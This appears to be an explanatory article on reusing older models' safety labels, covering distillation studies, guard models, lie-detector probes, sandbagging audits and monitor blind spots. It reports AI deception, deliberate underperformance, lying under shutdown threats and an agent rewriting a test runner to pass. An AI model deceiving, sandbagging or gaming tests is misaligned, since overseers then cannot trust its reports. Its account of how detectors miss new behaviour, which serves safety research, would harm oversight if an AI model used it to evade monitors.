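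For a direct test, researchers could give a weak and a strong model the same prompts and have the same people label both sets of responses. They could then train a classifier on the weak model's responses and test it on the strong model's. Any loss of accuracy would come from the change of policy alone.

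## What happens when a model is trained on another model's safety examples?

Developers can also train a new model directly on safe responses written by an older model, without using a separate judge. These examples can be inadequate in three ways. The older model may be weaker, so the new one learns its poor reasoning along with its good refusals. The older model may be equally capable but have habits of writing and reasoning that don't suit the new one. Or the examples may not cover the new model's own failures, just as the weak coding agent's records wouldn't if they never included a rewritten test runner. Most experiments vary more than one of these factors at once, so separating their effects takes some care.

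### Whose responses the student learns from

As before, the model in training is the student. The model that supplies examples or corrections is the teacher.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce finished responses, one token at a time. It minimises the sum of −ln p(token) over each response, where p is the student's probability for the next token given the text before it. The responses can come from any source, but the student is trained only to continue the partial responses that occur in them. If the teacher never starts a harmful answer, the student isn't trained to stop partway through one.

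Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β × [ln(p(better)/p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]

Here p₀ is the student's probability for a response before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the student favours the better response more than it did before training. Either response can come from the student, another model or a person.

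In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities for that text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities at every position. The student therefore gets corrections on its own text, including its mistakes. This closes the gap in coverage, but training now depends on how well the teacher judges the student's text, so a teacher that judges poorly brings back the problem of the weak labeller.

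### Small teachers and large students

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, paired seven teachers of 1.5B to 70B parameters with six students of 0.5B to 14B. They used a method called deliberative alignment:

1. The teacher receives a prompt together with written safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, filters the results.
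3. The student learns by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the rules.

The safety measure is attack success, the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that get a harmful answer. The table shows the results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with attack success averaged over three benchmarks. The last two columns give its accuracy on school mathematics and on multiple-choice exam questions.

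| Teacher | Attack success | Mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.5% | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.7% | 68.4% | 59.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.1% | 77.4% | 57.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.6% | 84.3% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.8% | 87.1% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18.0% | 84.1% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 47.9% | 67.8% | 58.7% |

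Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, even though they gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. The safest 14B student learned from an 8B model of a different family. Training on QwQ-32B's examples made the student less safe, raising attack success from 40% to 45% on one benchmark and from 35% to 54% on another. The 70B teacher raised a 1B Llama student's average attack success from 22% to 43%. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the safety gap between teacher and student is not proportional to the teacher's size or capability.

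However, the student lost much more of its general ability when the teacher was small. After learning from the 1.5B teacher, the 14B student scored 27.4% on exam questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper reports that this student lost between 48% and 57% of its ability overall.

Only four of the 42 pairs had a teacher smaller than the student: the 14B student with its three smallest teachers, and the 7B student with the 1.5B teacher. In all four, the student's average attack success was lower than with any teacher larger than itself, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The smaller teachers therefore didn't make these students less safe, but they did make most of them less capable. The filter may explain this, because Llama Guard could remove a harmful answer from any teacher but did not check whether the reasoning was sound. The loss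 of capability may also account for some of the low attack success. The 7B student solved only 24% of the mathematics problems after learning from the 1.5B teacher, and a model that weak may be unable to give useful harmful advice.

### Unsafe answers left over from the student

The students still gave some unsafe answers after learning to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests on which a single response had failed, more than half of the eight were safe. They then compared each student before and after the training. The two versions' token probabilities and internal activity at the final token were more similar on unsafe responses than on safe ones.

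To use this difference, the researchers kept whichever of the eight responses had internal activity least like the old model's. Across all 42 pairs, attack success fell by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on the three benchmarks, while picking a response at random changed it by less than 3%. Mathematics scores also fell by 8%, and exam scores by 11%.

This suggests that the teachers' examples missed some of the students' own failures. The students learned a new way of responding but sometimes fell back on the old one. The evidence is indirect, since a response can resemble the old model's for reasons unrelated to safety. The same selection method also helped little after ordinary instruction tuning, so the leftover behaviour may be a side effect of teaching a model to reason in this way.

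*DataRx* (2026) tests the choice of examples more directly by mixing safety examples into fine-tuning for ordinary tasks. Examples that exposed a model's weaknesses corrected it more strongly than examples for prompts it already refused, which mainly reinforced its existing behavior. An old safety dataset reflects the weaknesses of the model that produced it, so its value to a new model depends partly on how many of those weaknesses the new model shares.

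### Good answers from a stronger model, bad results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that, for safety, DPO does not work best when the better response in each pair comes from the best available model. They trained six models of 7B or 8B from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six first went through supervised fine-tuning that included 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF samples. The team then built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and tested each resulting model on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success averaged over the six models.

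| Better response | Worse response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | Rejected answer in the original dataset | 26% |
| Best from a pool of six similar models | Worst from the same pool | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 54% |
| A larger model's | Student's | 55% |
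| Preferred answer in the original dataset | Student's | 57% |

Pairs made entirely from the student's own responses gave the lowest attack success for all six models. With general prompts instead of safety prompts, the source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortcut. If GPT-4o writes every better response and the student writes every worse one, the student can lower its loss by learning to write like GPT-4o, without learning anything about harm. Consistent with this explanation, the loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the better responses from the worse ones nearly perfectly.

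Such a shortcut would nearly stop further learning because the size of each DPO update is proportional to σ(−m). At the start of training, m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. If differences in style alone push m up to 5, σ(−m) drops to about 0.007 and the update becomes about 75 times smaller, so the student learns little about which content is harmful.

The exact cue is still unknown. Attack success was 51% without controls, 49% when the team matched the lengths of the two responses, 60% when it cleaned up their formatting, and 53% when it paired only responses that were equally relevant to the prompt. Pairs whose responses the classifier could barely tell apart didn't give the best results either, probably because those responses differed little in safety.

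The comparison also mixes up the source of the responses with how they were labelled. A reward model ranked the student's own responses and those in the two pools, but GPT-4o's answers were automatically counted as better. Among the three methods that used the reward model, the student's own data led by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with its 40-point lead over the GPT-4o pairs. The ranking also depends on how safety is measured. GPT-4o scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. On a cruder measure that looks for refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did best, at 36%, against 54% for the student's own data.

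The most relevant result for a developer with old safety labels comes from the original dataset, where small Alpaca models wrote both responses. Training on these pairs gave an attack success rate of 26%, well below the 54% for pairs that used GPT-4o's answers. In this comparison, a weak source did less harm than a mismatch between the two responses in each pair.

### Fixed examples and fresh ones

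Even examples that a student wrote itself go out of date if they stay fixed while training changes the student. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that draw on the same collection of prompts in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. SafeChain uses fixed responses from a 70B teacher. ThinkSafe uses fixed responses that the student wrote before training, under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The team's own method, OPSA, has the student write new responses throughout training. OPSA's teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives safety instructions, so it is neither weaker than the student nor from a different family.

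The table shows average results for five reasoning models with 0.6B to 8B parameters. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests.

| Method | Who wrote the text | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 70B teacher, in advance | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | Student, in advance | 85.7 | 64.8 |
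| OPSA | Student, during training | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA's safety score was higher than ThinkSafe's on all five models. The difference was 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B, the two smallest, but only 0.30 on Qwen3-8B. OPSA also kept nearly all of the original models' reasoning ability.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the first ten tokens of a response, where a model typically commits to refusing or complying. They compared a safety-instructed teacher with an untrained student on the student's own harmful responses, and the two differed most in those tokens. Training on ThinkSafe's fixed examples left much of this difference in place, whereas OPSA removed more of it.

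The fresh text may not account for all of the gain. ThinkSafe's students learn from one token at each position, while OPSA's students receive the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. OPSA's team also chose its safety instructions from 30 candidates, based on how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In harder tests, which adapt requests to get past a model's safety training, OPSA had lower average attack success than ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons, but it did worse on three of the five models in the most adaptive test.

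In *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two models resisted more harmful requests after training on STAR-1, a small set of examples from an external model, than after ThinkSafe, which trains a student on its own text. Qwen3-1.7B resisted 88% of harmful requests after STAR-1 and 79% after ThinkSafe. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the figures were 92% and 70%. But the STAR-1 students were also less selective, refusing 23% and 29% of harmless requests, compared with 3% and 4% for the ThinkSafe students.

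Fresh text also has problems. As the student's unsafe response gets longer, the teacher becomes less likely to steer it back to a safe ending, even though the teacher is the same model with extra instructions. A separate, weaker teacher might well do worse on text it would never have written. Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and that 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. Many differed only because the safety instructions had changed the teacher's style.

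EOPSA keeps responses short until the teacher can correct longer ones reliably, and trains only on tokens related to safety. With EOPSA, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 91.2% of harmful requests, up from 88.7% with OPSA, and its reasoning score rose from 59.9 to 61.7. Even a teacher that shares the student's weights can therefore differ enough from the student to do some damage.

### Moving safety from a small model to a larger one

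In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B, that was very safe but not very capable. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals and educational articles, then pretrained the model on them. Its safety survives later training unusually well. After ordinary safety training, 0.2% of attacks on it succeeded, and this rose to only 0.8% when the researchers trained it further on school mathematics. But it averaged 27% on four general tests, compared with 48% for SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design.

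The researchers tried to pass this durable safety on to SmolLM2 using off-policy distillation, where the student learned from SafeLM's responses, and on-policy distillation, where SafeLM corrected the student's own responses. The table gives attack success before and after the extra mathematics training.

| Training | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
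| Off-policy, from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| On-policy, from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

Off-policy and on-policy distillation from SafeLM looked equally good until the students were trained on mathematics. After that, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than one trained without distillation. A developer who tested the models only right after distillation would have missed this difference.

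This is the clearest evidence that another model's examples can miss the student's own failures, because both versions used the same teacher and student. On-policy training made harmful words much less likely at the places where the original SmolLM2 would write them. Off-policy training had far less effect, presumably because SafeLM's own responses seldom reached such places. The two versions also measured the KL divergence in opposite directions, so the source of the examples wasn't the only difference between them.

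Shang and colleagues then used the same 1.7B teacher for two larger students from another family, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the method had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After the mathematics training, attack success was 11.6% for the 3B student and 11.9% for the 8B student, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% after ordinary safety training. SmolLM2 benefited more. With a cruder way of matching tokens, attack success against the 3B student reached 23.6%, which was worse than with no distillation. Differences between model families can weaken the transfer even when the student writes all the text.

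With the weak teacher, the larger students' general ability stayed about the same for the 3B model and rose from 52.1% to 54.5% for the 8B model. In Pathmanathan and Huang's study, by contrast, a 1.5B teacher severely degraded a 14B student. On-policy training may partly explain the difference, but even the off-policy SmolLM2 student lost only 1.5 points. A more important reason is probably that Shang and colleagues gave ordinary instruction data 30% of the weight in their training loss, specifically to protect the students' ability.

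The study had only one teacher, SafeLM, because few safety-pretrained models exist. The student's safety was also less durable than the teacher's. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, the on-policy SmolLM2 student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM stayed much safer. On-policy distillation also requires collecting new responses from the student throughout training.

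### Why a stronger teacher can still damage reasoning

In separate 2026 experiments, researchers fine-tuned student models on answers that other models, the teachers, gave to everyday chat prompts. The examples had nothing to do with safety, which helps isolate the effect of training on another model's text. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Qwen models lost ability even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. A line fitted to the results for all teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally capable.

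The researchers tentatively conclude that the student picks up the teacher's reasoning style and reasons badly in it. By style they mean a model's habitual phrases, steps, checks and layout. A model's earlier reinforcement learning gave it practice only in its own style. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their mathematics with LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8B Llama model. Several results support this explanation:

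- A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its performance, although those answers had nothing to do with the test problems. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence.
- Performance also recovered when they started the student's answer with some text from its original version. The same text helped Llama models much less.
- Training on lists of numbers from the same teacher did much less damage than training on its chat answers, though the student found the numbers harder to predict.
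- Models with a separate reasoning mode kept more of their ability when they trained only on final answers and then reasoned as usual in the test.
- Some students lost less ability when the training prompts already contained examples of the teacher's answers, which the researchers removed for the test. Other students hardly benefited.

The team also tested whether the training had caused general damage to the students' weights. They mixed two kinds of training data, labeled each kind in the prompt, and found the loss of ability under only one of the labels. General damage would have appeared under both.

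The researchers regard each piece of evidence as weak on its own. A 70B Llama model recovered only partly after training that changed all of its weights. Models trained on their own answers in the voice of a pirate lost almost nothing, so an odd style isn't enough to cause the loss. If the explanation is right, the harm must come from a change in how the model works through a problem.

If a model loses ability after training on old safety examples, a developer might therefore blame a weak teacher when the real cause is an unfamiliar style. In Pathmanathan and Huang's study, though, the teacher's weakness probably did matter. Six of their seven teachers had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and presumably had similar styles, yet the 1.5B teacher's examples did far more damage than the 32B teacher's.

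Retraining on the student's own answers could undo some of the safety training, even though it looks like an easy repair. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe responses were the ones most like the old model's, and the chat experiments did not measure safety. A developer would at least need to check the student's earlier answers for harmful content before using them this way.

### When errors the model never makes teach more

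In a 2026 test of honesty training, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that training a student on its own mistakes worked worse, although it should work better if examples often fail because they miss those mistakes. They used self-report fine-tuning, in which a model answers a factual question, wrongly in half of the training examples, and then learns to say truthfully whether its answer was wrong. The aim is for the model to also admit to more serious things, such as a hidden goal.

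The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on two sets of examples built from the same questions. The wrong answers in one set were GPT-4.1's own mistakes, and those in the other were answers it had not given in ten attempts. The researchers then gave the trained models answers to defend, half of them wrong, told them to conceal any mistake, and asked whether the answers were truthful. The score was the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for correct ones. The model trained on the answers it had not given scored 48 points, while the model trained on its own mistakes scored 5, no better than GPT-4.1 without this training. The gap was even wider when the models acted as tutors with a secret objective and the researchers asked about that objective.

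But the more honest model also became much less reliable. It was wrong 48% of the time on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors and 9% for the untrained model. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute this to the format of the examples, which trains the model to give wrong answers as well as to confess them. They therefore consider the method suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

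These errors didn't come from the student, but it's hard to call their source weaker, since the researchers picked the wrong answers deliberately. The examples excluded the student's own failures by design, yet taught it more than those failures did. Mistakes that GPT-4.1 made 13% of the time gave nearly the same training results as mistakes it made 65% of the time. This counts against one possible explanation, that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes and so doesn't learn honesty from confessing to them. Both trained models also rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, which counts against the possibility that the model learned only to disown its own answers.

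The team therefore has no confirmed explanation, and they couldn't look for one in GPT-4.1's internal activity because the model is closed. All the results come from that one model and mostly from a single random seed, so another model or another run might behave differently.

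## Do harm detectors built on one model's outputs work on another's?

Developers can also use old safety labels to train a detector instead of the new model itself. The detector scores the new model's behaviour and flags anything that looks harmful or deceptive. If the labels describe only the old model's behaviour, the detector may misjudge behaviour that only the new model shows. Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text face a further problem, because the same text can produce different activity in a different model.

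### How detectors work and how to score them

A text classifier reads the prompt, the response or both. Many are language models, known as guard models, such as the Llama Guard filter in the deliberative alignment experiments. A guard model can classify any system's output because it needs only the text.

A linear probe scores text using the numbers that a model computes internally while processing it. At a chosen layer, these numbers form a vector x, often with several thousand entries. The probe's score is w·x + b, where w and b are learned from labelled examples. A probe takes very little compute to run, but its weights w are meaningful only for the internal activity they were fitted to.

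Both kinds of detector score each response, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a response is flagged. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Suppose four lies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four lies and one of the five honest answers, so its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%.

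AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the lie has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Suppose a new model's lies score half as high as the old model's, at 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15, while its honest answers score the same. At the old threshold, the detector misses every lie and its false-positive rate stays at 20%. To catch three of the four lies again, the developer has to lower the threshold to about 0.25, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. The same loss of accuracy can therefore appear as missed harm or as false alarms, depending on whether the developer keeps the old threshold or lowers it.

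### Guard models on several models' responses

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered the same 6,000 prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so with just one model and only 18 with all seven. An old model's safe answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a new model will answer it safely, so a detector has to evaluate the new model's response.

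Only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, so even a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 33 harmful and 96 harmless responses in every 1,000. Without further training, Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the harmful responses, and only 17% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Fine-tuning on labelled responses from the seven models raised these figures to 88% and 75%. Some of that gain came from learning the study's own definition of harm. The test responses also came from the same seven models, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a different model's responses.

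Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, scored guard models separately on ten chat models' responses. The original Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses it flags with the share of flagged responses that are harmful, ranged from 44 on Llama 2's responses to 75 on Koala's. The team concludes that guards are not very robust to a change of response model. But F1 also depends on how often each model gives harmful responses, so it can vary even when a guard is equally good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. For example, a detector that flags 80% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 84 if half the responses are harmful and 59 if a tenth are.

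More capable models also produce new kinds of text, such as written reasoning. A guard trained on models' written reasoning outperformed LlamaGuard-4 by 36% on this kind of text (*ReasoningShield*, 2025).

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tested linear probes as lie detectors on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples that each pair a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. A probe flagged suspicious answers for a simulated expensive, reliable labeller, and a simulated cheap labeller judged the rest. The cheap labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie only about 12% of the time. The team trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train the final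 model.

Undetected deception, the share of the final model's responses that are deceptive and escape the detector, fell as model size increased. Even when the probe caught 99% of the lies in the labelling data, this share was 34% for a Llama model with 1B parameters and 14% for one with 405B. GPT-4o decided which responses were deceptive and agreed with human labels 86% of the time, so some of these cases may be its errors. The rest are new lies by the trained model that the probe did not detect.

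The detectors did much worse on DolusChat when they were trained on other datasets. Those datasets were MASK, which has 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, which has 612 simple statements. The table shows the share of honest DolusChat answers that each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
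|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

For Qwen, the transferred detectors would send around half of all honest answers to the expensive labeller, which would remove most of the savings that justify the method. The labels were not the problem, nor were they for the reward models that earlier experiments moved between datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues could also set each threshold using labelled lies from DolusChat. A developer without such labels would have to keep the old threshold and might miss lies instead.

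DolusChat's answers come from people or leading commercial models. In another experiment, the team had the models being trained write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. When set to catch a high share of deceptive answers, a detector trained on the original text also flagged more than half of an 8B model's own truthful answers.

The detector in that comparison was probably trained on text from stronger writers and tested on text from a weaker one. The opposite case is closer to reusing a weak policy's labels. A detector trained on the 70B model's own answers had almost as many false positives when tested on DolusChat's original text. When the detector was both trained and tested on the model's own answers, false positives stayed low up to a true-positive rate of 90%. The two sets of answers differed in length and style, so the gap doesn't come from capability alone.

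These false alarms mostly added labelling time rather than making the final models less honest. At 70B, the final models were about equally deceptive whichever combination of text the team used. A cheaper version of the method, which rejects every flagged answer whether or not it is true, did about as well. This held even in an 8B experiment where a detector trained on MASK wrongly flagged up to about half of DolusChat's truthful answers. The team didn't check whether rejecting truthful answers damaged the model's other abilities.

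In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained probes to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in stronger models using transcripts from a weaker one. In these transcripts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems either normally or under instructions to underperform. The researchers note that even the normal transcripts may look like underperformance by the stronger models' standards. The label "honest effort" is correct for the 8B model, but the same poor answer from a stronger model could well be sandbagging.

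### Training on a model's own lies

One possible remedy for the many errors caused by a change of author is to train the detector on lies by the model it will monitor. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example in a roleplay or with a threat of shutdown. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 decided whether the second was a lie. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

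They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. On the kinds used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning.

This difference in AUROC has a large effect on false positives. If lies and honest answers have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 that catches 90% of lies wrongly flags about 15% of honest answers. A detector that catches the same share of lies flags about 63% of honest answers if its AUROC is 0.75, and about 71% if it is 0.70.

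Transfer depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task could detect deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) at chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never detected sandbagging. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't improve transfer, and most of the gain came within the first 400 examples. A detector trained on a policy's own outputs may therefore still miss that policy's new behaviour. For example, a detector trained on the strong coding agent's labelled commands could miss the agent's first rewrite of a test runner.

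The labels may explain part of the failure. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original labels, including 46% of those in a setting that tests whether a model favours its own earlier answers. An unsure model that changes its mind to agree with a user may not be lying, and a model playing a company spokesperson may not treat its statements as its own beliefs. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement or roleplay, which would help only in the setting those cases came from.

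Larger models often did better without fine-tuning, though not in every comparison. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models were also better at detecting lies in a transcript presented as another AI's than at answering whether they themselves had lied. Using a larger model as the monitor is a good option for small systems, but developers of the most capable model have no larger model to use.

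### When the internal representation moves

An embedding is a vector that a language model produces to represent text. Developers often train a small classifier on embeddings and keep using it after they update the model. Every label on the old text stays correct, but the updated model represents that text differently.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic online comments from Qwen embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments to simulate a change of model. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

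The paper describes this noise as a turn of about 1°, but the turn is about 31°. Each embedding has length 1 and 896 coordinates. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate, so its length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which is large enough to turn the embedding that far. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because adding the vector moves all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and so should hardly affect AUROC.

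Real updates can rotate a model's activations just as much while harming probes far less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning (a distilled model) and one tuned to follow instructions. Activations on individual prompts rotated by roughly 16° to 38° in the distilled models, and the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° across all eight successors. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

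A likely reason is that the simulated noise moves every comment in its own random direction, which scrambles the order of the scores. Fine-tuning probably moves similar prompts in similar ways, so most of the order survives. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation and list the size of real drift as unknown. Their conclusion that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate is based on comparing a 0.6B base model with a 4B tuned one, so the difference in size could also explain the result. In Tsatsos's comparison of models of equal size, a probe trained on the successor did slightly better than the base model's own probe in all eight cases.

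A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on an unrelated one, because the models' activation coordinates mean different things and may differ in number. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through the original and new models and calculated the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, which needs no safety labels. On tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model.

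The probes did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. For the second type, about 31% of the drop came from changes in the labels, because a prompt that sways one model may not sway another. As with the password file, the correct label depends on what the model does next.

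*Represented but misread* (2026) also found that probes transferred between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss when they read activity at the words of a text, but only partly when they read activity where the model forms its answer. The evidence on real updates is therefore fairly reassuring for detectors that judge prompts, but much less so for detectors of a model's own behaviour.

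### False alarms and missed harm

Detectors raise false alarms on harmless behaviour that resembles labelled harm, and they miss harm that doesn't resemble the labelled examples. Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 38% to 68% after he moved the probes to the distilled models. When he set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the probes' original dataset, the base-model probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, even though the model hadn't changed.

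When people review only the responses a detector flags, they notice its false alarms but not the harm it misses. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, in which doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Checking only the positive results makes a test's true-positive rate look too high, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains.

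Suppose a strong model writes 10,000 responses, 400 of them harmful, and an old detector flags 80 of the harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. If reviewers check only the 176 flagged responses, they never see the other 320 harmful ones, so the detector's true-positive rate looks like 100% when it is 20%. If the rate then drops to 10%, reviewers see fewer harmful responses, which would also happen if the model had become safer. An alarm for unusual inputs may show that something has changed, but not how many harmful responses the detector misses.

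The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how often it missed cheating. The team still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Cases found by hand can be used to estimate how often a monitor misses known kinds of cheating, but not kinds that nobody has found yet.

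## How can the missing labels be obtained?

The most direct way to label a strong system's new behaviour is to let the system act and have a judge assess its actions. This covers the behaviour that existing labels miss, but developers have to run the system before they know whether it is safe, and the judge has to understand actions that no weaker system took. Methods that avoid these requirements depend on the assumption that something learned from a weaker system, or in other situations, also applies to the strong system's new behaviour.

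### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed the best-known algorithm of this kind, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), for policies that imitate an expert. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
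2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation it reaches.
3. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

A learner that stops after step 1 is subject to the imitation bound described earlier, which grows with the square of the episode length, T. If its average error rate in the situations the expert encounters is ε, the chance that it has left those situations by any given step is at most Tε. Even if it then errs at every step, it makes at most T × Tε = T²ε mistakes on average. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the previous one. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

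If ε is instead the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over right after it. To prove this, Ross and colleagues replace the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the learner and the expert choose different actions, which happens with average probability ε, and it then adds at most u.

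With u = 2 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.2. But if nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then 10, the same as without DAgger. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible harm, such as a coding agent deleting a customer database that has no backup, and stronger for mistakes an expert can quickly repair, such as a bad edit to a function.

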